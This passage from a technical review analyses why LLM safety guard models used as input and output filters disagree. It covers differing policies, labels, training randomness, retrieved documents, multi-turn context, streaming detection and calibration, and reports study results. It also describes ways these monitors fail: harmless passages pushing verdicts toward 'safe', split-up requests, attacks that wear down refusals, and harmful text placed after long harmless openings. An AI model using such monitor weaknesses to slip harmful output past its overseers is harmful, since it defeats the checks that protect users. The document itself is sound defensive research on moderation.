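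Once the guard has three verdicts, an operator can read them in two ways. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, the better choice depends on the benchmark:

| Prompt benchmark | F1, strict mode | F1, loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 68.8 | 81.3 |
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 |

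The choice between loose and strict mode changed the F1 score by an average of 7.5 points across seven prompt benchmarks and 1.8 points across seven response benchmarks. This fits the observation that policies differ more on prompts. If an operator runs the input filter in loose mode and the output filter in strict mode, the filters will disagree by design on controversial content, even if the same model is used for both.

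The extra class helped most where a two-way guard had been too strict. On ToxicChat, a 4-billion-parameter version without the class scored 71.1, while the version with it scored 80.9 in loose mode (before the correction by the teacher model). But the report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, which somewhat overstates the guard's performance. A live service has no labels to show which mode fits, so someone has to choose the policy first.

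The "controversial" label suggests that reasonable policies would disagree about a text, but the team assigned it when two models with different training mixes disagreed. The models' disagreement may reflect a difference in policy, but it may also mean that the text was hard for a model to classify. The team did not have people check whether each controversial text was a matter of policy.

### Labels from different annotators and teacher models

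Even two developers who agree on a policy may train on different labels. An older experiment gives some idea of how much this matters. In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) trained the language model BERT separately on each of eight public datasets of offensive and inoffensive posts. They added a ready-made classifier, Detoxify, and ran all nine on three million YouTube comments, a million each from the channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC.

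The classifiers agreed poorly. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was 0.27 on the CNN comments, 0.25 on Fox News and 0.22 on MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments got no flags, and only 0.03% were flagged by all nine classifiers. About 17.5% got exactly one flag, so a platform would have removed each of those comments only if it had picked the one classifier that flagged it. Another 10.1% got four or five flags, an almost even split.

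Eight of the nine models shared an architecture, so most of the disagreement must come from their training data. Besides their labels, the datasets differed in the kinds of posts they contained, which came from sites as different as Facebook and Gab, and their makers had different ideas of what to collect.

A dataset's labels also depend partly on who annotates it. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked Democrats, Republicans and Independents to judge a sample of the comments, deliberately including some that the classifiers disagreed about. Democrats and Independents agreed the most, with a kappa of 0.43. Every pair of groups still agreed with each other more than any group did with any classifier.

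These kappas reflect how small classifiers behaved in 2023. They are lower than the 0.47 to 0.66 in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, but the texts, the definitions of harm and the share of flagged items all differ, so the comparison can't show that guards have become more consistent.

Developers now often use language models to produce the labels, which replaces differences between annotators with differences between teacher models. For Qwen3Guard, several Qwen models labelled the unlabelled data, and a vote among them decided each label. These votes reached an F1 above 0.9 on a small set with human labels, but across a million examples even a small error rate means the guard learns from many wrong verdicts. A developer who uses a different teacher will get different errors.

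### Chance in training

Even if two developers used the same policy, categories, labels and starting model, their guard models would still disagree on some texts because training involves randomness.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, measured disagreement between classifiers that detect toxic text. They trained a small language model 40 times on the same dataset, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's "random" choices. They discarded five versions that did noticeably worse than a published model of the same type. The other 35 were about equally accurate.

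At least two of the 35 versions gave opposite verdicts on 34.2% of the test sentences, and the average pair disagreed on 8.3%. With a second model and dataset, at least two of 16 equally accurate versions gave opposite verdicts on 23.9% of the sentences, and the average pair disagreed on 6.9%.

The seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the classifier's last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of a sentence into a verdict. Training adjusts the model a little after each batch of examples, so a different start and a different order lead to different final parameters. Many of the resulting models fit the training data about equally well but put the boundary between toxic and harmless in slightly different places. A sentence close to the boundary can therefore get different verdicts from different models. Sentences far from it get the same verdict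 every time.

Equal accuracy does little to prevent this. Suppose two classifiers both have an error rate of $e$. If the first is wrong on its own for a share $u$ of the texts, the second must also be wrong on its own for a share $u$, or their error rates would differ. With only two possible verdicts, the classifiers disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate is

$$d = 2u, \qquad 0 \le d \le 2e$$

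Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate on the same texts could agree on all of them or disagree on as many as 20%, so their accuracy scores alone don't show how often they disagree.

The 8.3% figure is more useful for comparing an input filter with an output filter, because the 34.2% figure counts a sentence if any two of the 35 models conflict, and so would rise with more models. Most of the conflicts were also lopsided. On a typical disputed sentence, about 5 of the 35 models (14%) gave one verdict and the other 30 gave the opposite verdict. Other researchers have proposed taking a majority vote over several retrained copies, which would restore the usual verdict in most of these cases but would require running several models.

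The models conflicted more often on sentences where human annotators had also disagreed, but they still conflicted on some easier ones, where the annotators had been unanimous. A verdict that depends on luck looks as firm as any other, so, as Gomez and colleagues point out, finding these cases requires comparing several models.

This effect, which statisticians call predictive multiplicity, also occurs outside moderation. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, used it by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores each reviewer saw.

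These rates may not apply to current guard models. The datasets were deliberately difficult, and the published reference model classified only 58.1% of the sentences correctly on one of them. Ordinary traffic, which is mostly harmless and easy to classify, would produce fewer conflicts. The classifiers were also much smaller than most of today's guards. An operator can measure the effect of chance in training by retraining a filter with a new random seed and counting the verdicts that change. If the input and output filters disagree about the same texts far more than the two versions of that filter do, chance is not the main reason.

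### Would one shared written policy remove the gap?

A shared policy would remove some of the disagreement, but the evidence suggests that a good deal would be left.

The case for writing a definition is clearest when systems have to work without one. Fasching and Lelkes (*Model-Dependent Moderation*, 2025) compared how seven systems judged hate speech and deliberately gave them no definition of it. The systems were the moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, Google's Perspective API, and four general models of that time (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The researchers generated more than 1.3 million sentences by combining 125 groups of people with stock phrases, so they could change a sentence's target without changing the rest of it.

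On the hateful sentences, the average score ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The systems disagree less about verdicts than about scores, because they use their scales differently. OpenAI's service, for example, appeared to flag anything above about 0.40, and Mistral's anything above 0.629.

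The disagreements over positive sentences are harder to explain. Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to sentences that praised members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave them 0.03. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored friendly sentences containing racial slurs, especially slurs against Black people, at 0.855 to 0.998, while OpenAI's service scored them at 0.018 to 0.142. No choice of threshold reconciles gaps that large. Fasching and Lelkes suggest that some systems respond mainly to who or what a sentence mentions and others to its overall sentiment. A written rule could settle whether a slur is always hateful or whether the rest of the sentence can make it acceptable, and both filters could then apply that rule.

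Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested what happens when models do get the same written rules. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and had several models that can read both text and images apply the platform's policy. The full version had 177 rules in about 3,000 words, covering label definitions, the reasons behind the policy, and detailed instructions with exceptions. The detailed instructions came from Hive, which automates some of Bluesky's labels, because Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow.

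Giving a model more or less of the policy left 95–96% of its decisions unchanged. But most posts are harmless under any version of the rules, and the detailed rules still roughly halved the share flagged in a random sample.

Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, usually chose the same label too. Their agreement was lowest on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, at 0.78 on Gwet's AC1, which has a maximum of 1 like kappa but corrects for chance differently. This score counts only identical labels as agreement, so some of the disagreements wouldn't change the result of a filter that only blocks or passes text. For instance, Gemma labeled one crude post about Christ "intolerance" and Qwen labeled it "rude", but a platform could act on either label.

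GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 differed more in what they flagged. With the full policy, GPT-5.6 flagged about one and a half times as many of the 1,000 random posts as Gemini 3.5 did (calculated from their precision and recall). Human annotators had marked only 2.7% of those posts as unsafe, so the difference is a couple of dozen posts at most.

### Which rules the models cited, and who was right

Majumdar and colleagues then asked the models to explain their decisions on the already moderated posts and quote the supporting rules. About 40% of the 177 rules never appeared in either Gemma's or Qwen's citations. When the two models chose the same label, they cited each rule with similar frequency (rank correlation 0.82). When they disagreed, the correlation fell to 0.58. A second measure, which is 0 when two sets of citations have the same distribution, rose from 0.08 to 0.36.

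In one common pattern, Gemma labelled a post "rude" and cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen labelled it safe and cited an exception. Both had the same policy in front of them. They differed over which part of it applied, much as two human moderators might. (The citations are explanations that the models wrote on request, so they may not reflect what actually produced the verdict.)

Two of the researchers independently judged which model was right in each disagreement, choosing Gemma, Qwen, both or neither. They agreed only weakly with each other, with a kappa of 0.27 on which decision was better and 0.25 on which had better support from the policy. Annotators had reached a kappa of 0.81 when the team labelled the whole set of 4,000 posts, so people could apply the policy consistently to most posts but not to the ones that divided the models.

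When Gemma labelled a post "sexual" and Qwen labelled it "porn", the annotators preferred Gemma's decision 89% of the time. A clearer definition, or a correction to one model, might resolve disagreements like these. But when one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the annotators agreed with each other on the better decision only 40% of the time.

### Guards that don't follow the policy they are given

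A shared policy also helps only if both filters can follow it, and specialised guards followed policies badly. Majumdar and colleagues gave the full Bluesky policy to two guards, Llama Guard 4 and Shieldstral, and compared each with the general-purpose model it came from. Shieldstral's developers had trained it to accept any policy the operator supplies.

| Judge, using Bluesky's policy | Random posts flagged | Precision on random posts | Recall on random posts | Already moderated posts flagged |
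|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 54.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (its base model) | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 91.7% |
| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 96.0% |
| Mistral (its base model) | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 93.3% |
| Human annotators | 2.7% | – | – | 83.7% |

Llama Guard and its base model flagged similar shares of the random posts, but Llama Guard caught far fewer of the harmful ones, so the models again reached different verdicts despite similar totals. On the already moderated posts, one model flagged 55% and the other 92% under the same written policy. The policy did have some effect on Llama Guard, which had flagged 11.5% of the random posts with a precision of only 0.09 when it used its built-in categories. But training on a fixed list of harms seems to have left it less able to apply a different list.

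Shieldstral had the opposite problem. It caught nearly everything harmful and flagged about a third of ordinary posts along with it.

This test was unusual for both guards because their developers built them to judge prompts and AI responses, not social media posts with images. They may follow a new policy better when the text is closer to what they trained on. Still, an operator can't assume that two guards given the same policy document will apply it the same way, and has to check their verdicts on examples.

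A good policy can fill in missing categories, such as fraud for ShieldGemma, and state whether praise containing a slur counts as hate speech, but it can't make two separately trained models classify every borderline text the same way. A longer policy could add a rule for each kind of post that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe. Someone would first have to decide what each rule should be, though, and the two people who tried mostly disagreed.

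## How does what a filter can see change its verdict?

Two filters can follow the same policy and still disagree because one receives more text than the other. Lenin and colleagues organised the training data for their output guard, HaloGuard 2.0, around the same 46 written policies as their earlier input guard, HaloGuard 1.0, so that an operator could compare the two verdicts policy by policy. However, only HaloGuard 2.0 receives the response. The difference can widen if an application passes retrieved documents, system prompts or earlier messages to only one filter.

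### Harmless documents

An application that retrieves documents can run its input filter on the user's question before the search, and its output filter on the full prompt, including the documents. The two filters then judge different versions of the same request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by giving the same guard both versions.

The researchers collected 6,795 harmful questions from seven benchmarks and retrieved five English Wikipedia passages for each. The five guards were three versions of Llama Guard and two sizes of gpt-oss, a general OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard. As an input filter, each guard judged the question alone and then with the passages. As an output filter, it judged the same response twice, once after the question alone and once after the question with the passages. The 54,179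 responses came from eight models. The researchers also ran the test on 1,569 safe questions that sound risky.

The passages changed neither what the user asked nor what the model answered, so a steady guard would have kept its verdict. These are the averages over the five guards:

| What the guard judged | Verdicts that changed | Changes from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions | 10.9% | 72% |
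| Safe questions | about 14% | 33% |
| Responses to harmful questions | 8.4% | 64% (of 150 checked by hand) |

The passages mostly pushed the input guards towards "safe", on both harmful and safe questions. On harmful questions, a change from right to wrong is a change from "unsafe" to "safe". On safe questions, two thirds of the changes corrected a false alarm, which is also a change from "unsafe" to "safe". The researchers suggest that guards may associate encyclopaedic text with harmless content, or may default to "safe" when the text gets more complicated, but they didn't test either explanation.

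Results varied widely between guards, which the averages don't show. Llama Guard 4 changed 24% of its verdicts on harmful questions, and about 90% of those changes were to "safe", a net increase of about 19 missed questions in every 100.

A single passage caused most of the changes, and further passages added little. Random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts. They caused fewer changes than relevant passages for most guards, but more for Llama Guard 4 when it was used as an input filter.

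A guard that was steady in one role was not always steady in the other. The smaller gpt-oss was the second steadiest input filter but the least steady output filter, changing about 15% of its verdicts on responses. Llama Guard 4 was the least steady input filter but the steadiest of the three Llama Guards as an output filter. So an operator who uses one guard for both jobs can't assume that documents will affect both verdicts in the same way.

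She and her colleagues tried two simple remedies. Letting the larger gpt-oss reason for longer reduced verdict changes by only about 0.5 percentage points for inputs and 1.5 for outputs. Telling the guards to ignore retrieved documents reduced the changes for three of the five input guards and all five output guards. But for four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining changes went from right to wrong.

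The study treats every change of verdict as a fault because it assumes that the passages are harmless. That assumption is reasonable for Wikipedia, but less so for documents in general. A retrieved file could contain the harmful instructions a user is looking for, or a hidden command to the model, and a filter that changed its verdict because of either would be correct.

### System prompts, role tags and templates

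A guard that is a language model usually receives more than the user's words. HaloGuard 2.0 receives a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses, a list of 27 categories, the prompt and the response, in that order. Other guards have their own templates, with role tags that mark whether the user or the model wrote each piece of text. The tags matter because the same sentence may be a request for harm when it comes from the user but harmful help when it comes from the model.

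Before an application calls the main model, it typically combines a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), any documents and the user's message. A developer can run the input filter on the raw message or on this combined prompt. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot has a system prompt with instructions to watch for signs of overdose and self-harm. If the filter receives this system prompt along with the paracetamol question, it has more alarming words to react to but also evidence that an ordinary pharmacy customer is asking, so its score could go up or down.

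If the application puts everything into one block tagged as the user's message, the guard has to infer which part to judge. The retrieval study similarly passed the question and its passages to the guard as a single query. It compared a bare question with a template filled with documents, so the template's wording may account for part of the effect. That would fit the finding that one passage had nearly as much effect as ten.

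*Why the same input passes Guardrails in Agent Builder*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that an input passed every check in the test mode of Agent Builder, OpenAI's tool for building workflows. The same input failed when it arrived through ChatKit, which connects a workflow to a chat window. The developer said the workflow and filter settings were identical, and asked whether ChatKit adds system context or sends the whole assembled prompt to the filter. The post doesn't establish the cause, and different model settings or a different order of checks could also explain the result. To find out, a developer would need to record the exact text the filter receives in each tool and run both versions through the same filter.

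Length limits can also remove text from a filter's view. She et al. had to leave Llama Guard 2 out of their tests with eight or more passages because most of the queries exceeded its length limit. HaloGuard 2.0 was trained on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. For longer responses, it scores one window from the start and one from the end, because an attacker could otherwise hide harmful text behind a long harmless opening. Together the windows cover roughly twice the training length, so the filter still misses the middle of a very long response.

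### Earlier messages in the conversation

Suppose the person asking about paracetamol had written three messages earlier that they wanted to end their life. The question looks like a common health question to a filter that reads only the latest message, but the earlier message is a good reason for a filter that reads the whole conversation to flag it. Better training wouldn't fix this for the first filter unless it also received the earlier messages.

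Harm can also build up without any single alarming message. A user might split a forbidden task into narrow technical questions, or collect harmless facts that together identify a private person. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this "conversational risk accumulation". The term applies when a conversation as a whole breaks the policy and every turn scores below the threshold when judged alone, but a filter with access to the earlier turns could detect the problem.

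Their stateful filter, meaning one that carries information from turn to turn, tracks three things. The first is how far the conversation has moved from its starting point:

$$S_1(t) = 1 - \cos(e_0, e_t)$$

Here $e_0$ is a numerical representation of the user's opening intent, and $e_t$ represents a summary of the conversation at turn $t$. The filter also records the people, organisations and places in the model's responses. The score for this record rises faster as the details about one of them approach a full profile. Finally, the filter measures whether the model's refusals have become less frequent over the last six turns. The simplest version takes a weighted average of the three and flags the conversation when the average passes a threshold.

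That version worked badly when the researchers tested it on 240 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each, half of them harmful and half harmless but on matching topics. Its AUROC, the chance that a random harmful conversation scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.598, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of the harmful conversations, it flagged two thirds of the harmless ones.

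The poor average came mostly from attacks that gradually collect personal details, where the filter's AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The filter was almost perfect on the other attacks, scoring 0.985 on split-up requests and 1.000 on users who wore down the model's refusals. In the personal-details group, the harmless conversations were about historical figures such as Marie Curie, and the software that picks out names found more to record in them than in the attacks, which used fictional targets.

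The refusal signal is also doubtful. It relies on a list of keywords, and its labels matched Llama Guard 3's on only 11.5% of 200 turns, which is no better than chance (kappa 0.00). But Llama Guard 3 classifies safety rather than refusal, so it may have been the wrong model to compare against.

History was more useful when a trained model interpreted it. A small neural network that used the three signals and a few other features reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the same test, and GPT-4o-mini reached 1.000 by reading the full transcripts. These high scores may mainly reflect an easy test, since the conversations were generated from templates. A harder test used 750 attacks written by people and 222 ordinary conversations. The smallest Qwen3Guard, reading full transcripts, scored 0.997, while the network scored 0.919 and a small Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. The attacks and the ordinary conversations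 came from different collections, so a model could have separated some of them by style.

These results favour giving a capable guard the full transcript over tracking a few hand-made signals, though rereading the transcript at every turn takes more computation. A long transcript also surrounds the latest message with more text, and the retrieval study suggests that harmless text can make a guard more likely to answer "safe".

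### Judging a response before it is finished

A streaming filter has to judge a response from its prefix, the part generated so far. Lenin and colleagues give the example of "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead into a refusal, a textbook overview or a dangerous procedure. A streaming filter can therefore make two mistakes that a filter reading the whole response can't. It can stop a response that would have stayed safe, or it can flag a harmful one after the user has already seen the harmful part.

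A prefix can also look worse than the whole. In the paracetamol answer, for instance, the dose figure comes before the safety advice.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, tested what happens when a classifier trained on complete responses has to judge prefixes. They fine-tuned language models on FineHarm, their dataset of about 29,000 exchanges, and ran them either once on the finished response or again after every new token. They compared these with their own model, the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained for unfinished text. All three rows below use a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the starting point:

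| Training and use | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses caught |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole responses, run once at the end | 6.7% | 92.3% |
| Trained on whole responses, run on every prefix | 36.8% | 98.4% |
| Trained for streaming, run on every token | 2.3% | 97.2% |

The second row shows many false alarms, even though the rule could require several flagged tokens before stopping a response. The researchers chose the best required number, $k$, between 1 and 10 on separate data. The number of checks can't fully explain the false alarms, because the streaming model made just as many checks and had few false alarms. Much of the problem seems to be that the classifier had learned to judge finished texts and was now reading unfinished ones.

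The streaming model learns from labels for both the whole response and each token. An extra term in training penalises it when it classifies the whole response as harmful without giving any token a high score. This encourages token scores that predict whether the full response will be harmful. In the test, the model stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average.

Those results come from held-out examples of the researchers' own dataset, and the model did worse on other data. *PGuard* (2026), a technical report from Alibaba's AAIG team on a competing guard, reports an F1 of 0.973 for the Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm but only 0.590 on responses to XSTest prompts, many of which sound dangerous but are harmless. The monitor also flagged about 9% of responses in a sample of real chatbot conversations that the Alibaba team treated as harmless.

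### What the labels mark as unsafe

To train a streaming filter, a developer has to decide which parts of a harmful response count as unsafe. Developers have made this choice in very different ways. (The descriptions of the Qwen and Anthropic classifiers come from Lenin and colleagues.)

| Streaming filter | What its training labels mark as unsafe |
|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | The nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence |
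| HaloGuard 2.0 | Every token from the point where the harm begins |
| PGuard | Selected positions near the end of each harmful segment |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | The response from the first point where most possible continuations are unsafe |
| Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers | Every prefix of a response that is harmful as a whole |

A response might spend two paragraphs on laboratory safety and then describe how to make a poison. At the end of the first paragraph, HaloGuard's labels would mark the text safe because they describe only what has been written so far, while Anthropic's would mark it unsafe because they describe the complete response. Two streaming filters with the same policy could therefore disagree about the same prefix and both be correct by their own definitions.

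Token labels are precise, but they take a lot of work to produce by hand and can be arbitrary. Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence and then used grammar to pick out the words, so a harmless noun in a harmful sentence gets a harmful label. The Alibaba team chose segments because harm usually emerges over a phrase or passage, and labelling every token would have taken more work. PGuard also differs in its input. It scores the main model's internal representations as that model processes the prompt and writes the response, without using a separate language model.

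Where harm begins in a training response matters as much as how developers label the response. In the first dataset for HaloGuard 2.0, 97.8% of the harmful responses were harmful from the first token. A guard could do well on such data by judging the prompt and ignoring the response. Lenin and colleagues checked for this with 332 pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe.

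The first version of the guard flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response. On the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. Although the guard was placed as an output filter, it was mostly classifying the prompt.

The researchers then trained a copy on 106,043 further responses, pairing safe and harmful answers to the same prompts. About half of the harmful answers opened with safe text. Averaging the copy's parameters with the original's produced the released guard, which had 38% fewer false alarms across six benchmarks. In an earlier round, averaging reduced the share of harm caught when it began mid-response from 72.6% to 47.6%, but raised overall F1 by 4.7 points.

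This makes reports of very early detection harder to interpret. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues found that the first 30% of a response carries most of the useful signal, and *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the harmful responses it detected were first flagged within the first 10% of tokens. That figure excludes the harmful responses PGuard missed, and if most of the test responses were harmful from the start, it can't show whether PGuard's flags depended on the response or the prompt. Testing with pairs like those used for HaloGuard would distinguish these two explanations.

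### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

An input filter usually gives one verdict on a prompt, but a streaming output filter may check the response hundreds of times. If each check has a probability $f$ of flagging a harmless response, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If each check has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless response, an output filter that runs 20 checks would flag about 2% of harmless responses. Checking after every token of a 500-token response would raise that to 39%. PGuard can score every tenth token instead, and those 50 checks would flag about 5%. An input filter that checks each prompt once at the same error rate would flag only 0.1% of harmless prompts, so the extra false alarms would show up as "output only" disagreements.

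Real checks are far from independent, because each prefix contains all of the previous one. If the errors were perfectly correlated, all 20 checks would be wrong about the same responses, and the total would stay at 0.1%. Actual filters fall somewhere between 0.1% and 2% in this example. PGuard's scores show how closely neighbouring checks can agree. On one benchmark, about 93% of the responses flagged by one version had scores above 0.5 for at least 50 tokens in a row. For versions that judged each position separately, the share was 60–69%. (Many of those flags were probably correct, so this is only indirect evidence about errors.)

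Well-tuned streaming filters can have very low false-alarm rates. In *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), a guard that scores every token had average false-alarm rates of 0.01% and 0.04% on responses from two models to five sets of harmless queries. If the checks on each token were independent, a 0.04% rate for a 500-token response would require a per-token rate below one in a million. In the Alibaba team's tests on everyday conversations, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard flagged 1.0% of responses, while the version that waits for the complete text flagged 2.2%.

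Developers can avoid the problem by setting the threshold for the whole response, not for a single check. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a paper on spotting AI-generated video, gives the general argument. When any check can raise the alarm, the false-alarm rate can only rise as more of the stream arrives. A developer can therefore take the highest score from each complete harmless example and choose a threshold that only, say, 1% of those scores reach. The false-alarm rate then stays at or below 1%, whichever check raises the alarm, as long as live traffic resembles the examples. Responses much longer than the examples could raise the rate again.

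A filter can also wait for more evidence before stopping a response. When Li and colleagues required more flagged tokens, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98, but recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A rule that needs a long run of high scores also misses harmful answers shorter than that run. To avoid this, HaloGuard 2.0 can flag a response on one very high score, but its multilingual version needs three high scores in a row, so it can't flag a response of one or two tokens.

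If the filter waits, the user also has more time to read harmful text. For the most severe policies, Lenin and colleagues recommend holding back a short stretch of the response so the filter can check it before the user sees it.

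## Do the two filters' scores mean the same thing, and can their thresholds be set together?

The two filters' scores usually don't mean the same thing, though an operator who sets both thresholds to 0.8 assumes they do. If a filter is calibrated, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. Guard models are rarely calibrated, and even two calibrated filters could need different thresholds. An operator can choose the two thresholds together, but applying a separate threshold to each score uses only part of the information in the two scores.

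### Why 0.8 can mean different things

Two calibrated scores aren't interchangeable if the filters predict different things. In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues collected, about 6.7% of malicious prompts drew a harmful response, compared with about 0.25% of benign ones. Suppose a calibrated input filter gives a prompt a score of 0.8, meaning an 80% chance that the prompt is malicious. The chance of a harmful response is then about 5% (0.8 × 6.7% + 0.2 × 0.25%). A score of 0.8 from a calibrated output filter would mean an 80% chance that the response is harmful, which is about 15 times as high.

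A score's meaning also depends on how common harmful texts are. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on a test set in which half of the texts are harmful. Among the texts that score 0.8 in that set, four are harmful for every harmless one, so a harmful text is four times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. In a service where only 1% of texts are harmful, four harmful texts would score 0.8 for every 99 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the texts with that score would be harmful.

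An input filter causes the same kind of shift for the output filter behind it. In the first section's worked example, an input filter that blocked what it flagged would cut the share of harmful exchanges reaching the output filter from 1% to about 0.1%. An output score that meant a 50% chance of harm before the input filter was added would then mean about 9%, if the filters' errors are independent. Tightening the input filter therefore makes an unchanged output filter's scores overstate the danger.

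### How far off the scores are

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine open guard models on twelve datasets, using a standard measure called expected calibration error (ECE). It starts from a filter's confidence, which is the probability the filter gives to its own verdict. A score of 0.1 therefore counts as 90% confidence that the text is safe. The researchers sorted the verdicts into 15 bins by confidence, then compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were right:

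$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of verdicts in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins and $N$ is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a guard gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 40 verdicts with 70% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are correct. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

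WildGuard had the lowest average calibration error on prompts, at 14.4%. MD-Judge, which judges only responses, had the lowest on responses, at 11.4%. Both are above 10%, which the researchers describe as the usual mark of poor calibration. These guards date from 2023 and 2024, but newer models have the problem too. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) found errors of 5% to 19% for 14 large general models, though on only 56 comments.

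Six of the nine guards can judge both prompts and responses. WildGuardMix, a dataset with separate labels for each, allows a comparison of the same guard in its two roles (ECE in per cent):

| Guard | WildGuardMix prompts | WildGuardMix responses | Average, seven prompt sets | Average, four response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6 | 14.2 | 28.5 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8 | 12.8 | 22.9 | 23.2 |
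| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5 | 11.1 | 16.1 | 24.0 |
| Aegis Guard (defensive) | 8.0 | 29.3 | 22.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis Guard (permissive) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 19.7 | 15.9 | 14.4 | 18.8 |

An operator who uses one guard to filter both prompts and responses can't assume that its scores are equally reliable for each. There is also no general rule about which scores to trust more. Llama Guard 3 was better calibrated on responses than on prompts in WildGuardMix, but worse on average across the other datasets.

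Most of the errors came from overconfidence. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts on the WildGuardMix prompts with 90% to 100% confidence, but far fewer than 90% of those verdicts were right.

The same threshold can also produce very different error rates on different texts. At a threshold of 0.5, which amounts to choosing the likelier verdict, Llama Guard 3 flagged 3.5% of the harmless responses in WildGuardMix and missed 35.6% of the harmful ones. On responses from HarmBench, it flagged 35.3% of the harmless ones and missed 3.7% of the harmful ones.

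Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, made the guards' calibration worse, mainly when the guards were classifying prompts rather than responses. On a HarmBench set that included jailbreaks, the six guards' ECE averaged about 51% on the prompts and 20% on the responses (calculated from the published figures). WildGuard still classified these prompts well, with an F1 of 92.8, but its ECE was 34.9%. Liu and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts differ more from the guards' training data than the responses to them do.

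Calibration on responses also varied with the model that wrote them. The original Llama Guard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 10.5% on responses from Llama 2 and 49.4% on those from Solar, another open model. Each group had only a few dozen responses, so the exact figures are uncertain. An operator who changes the main model may therefore have to recalibrate the output filter but not an input filter that judges intent.

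A low ECE doesn't guarantee that high scores are reliable. All nine guards had an ECE of 0.0% on GPT-4's responses to the jailbreaks, because GPT-4 refused clearly and its refusals were easy to classify. The guards were confident and correct in calling these responses safe, but that doesn't show what a score of 0.8 would mean. Most live traffic is also harmless, so a service could measure a low ECE even if its filter's high scores were badly wrong.

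### Judging a response that isn't there

An output filter's score may also partly measure the prompt. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts from WildGuardMix, replaced every response with a single space, and had three versions of Llama Guard classify the responses. A blank response can't harm anyone, so the models should have classified every one as safe.

| Guard | Average probability of "safe" after safe prompts | After unsafe prompts |
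|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 62.1% | 29.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 62.9% | 16.4% |

After an unsafe prompt, Llama Guard 3 gave an empty response an average harm score of about 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the prompt with a space, the model gave the empty response a 98.8% probability of being safe. Its score for the response therefore partly reflected the harmfulness of the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found something similar with the first version of HaloGuard 2.0, which often flagged a response before it became harmful.

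A blank response is unusual, so the guards may have had no clear basis for scoring one. That would help explain why their scores were also uncertain after safe prompts, but not why the prompt changed their scores so much.

If an output filter reacts this strongly to the prompt, its score repeats some of what the input filter has already measured. The two filters will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that the exchange is harmful. Their errors are also less likely to be independent, as the simplest theory of joint thresholds assumes they are.

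### What rescaling can and can't repair

The standard repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. It divides both logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, before turning them into a score:

$$s_T = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}/T} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}/T}}$$

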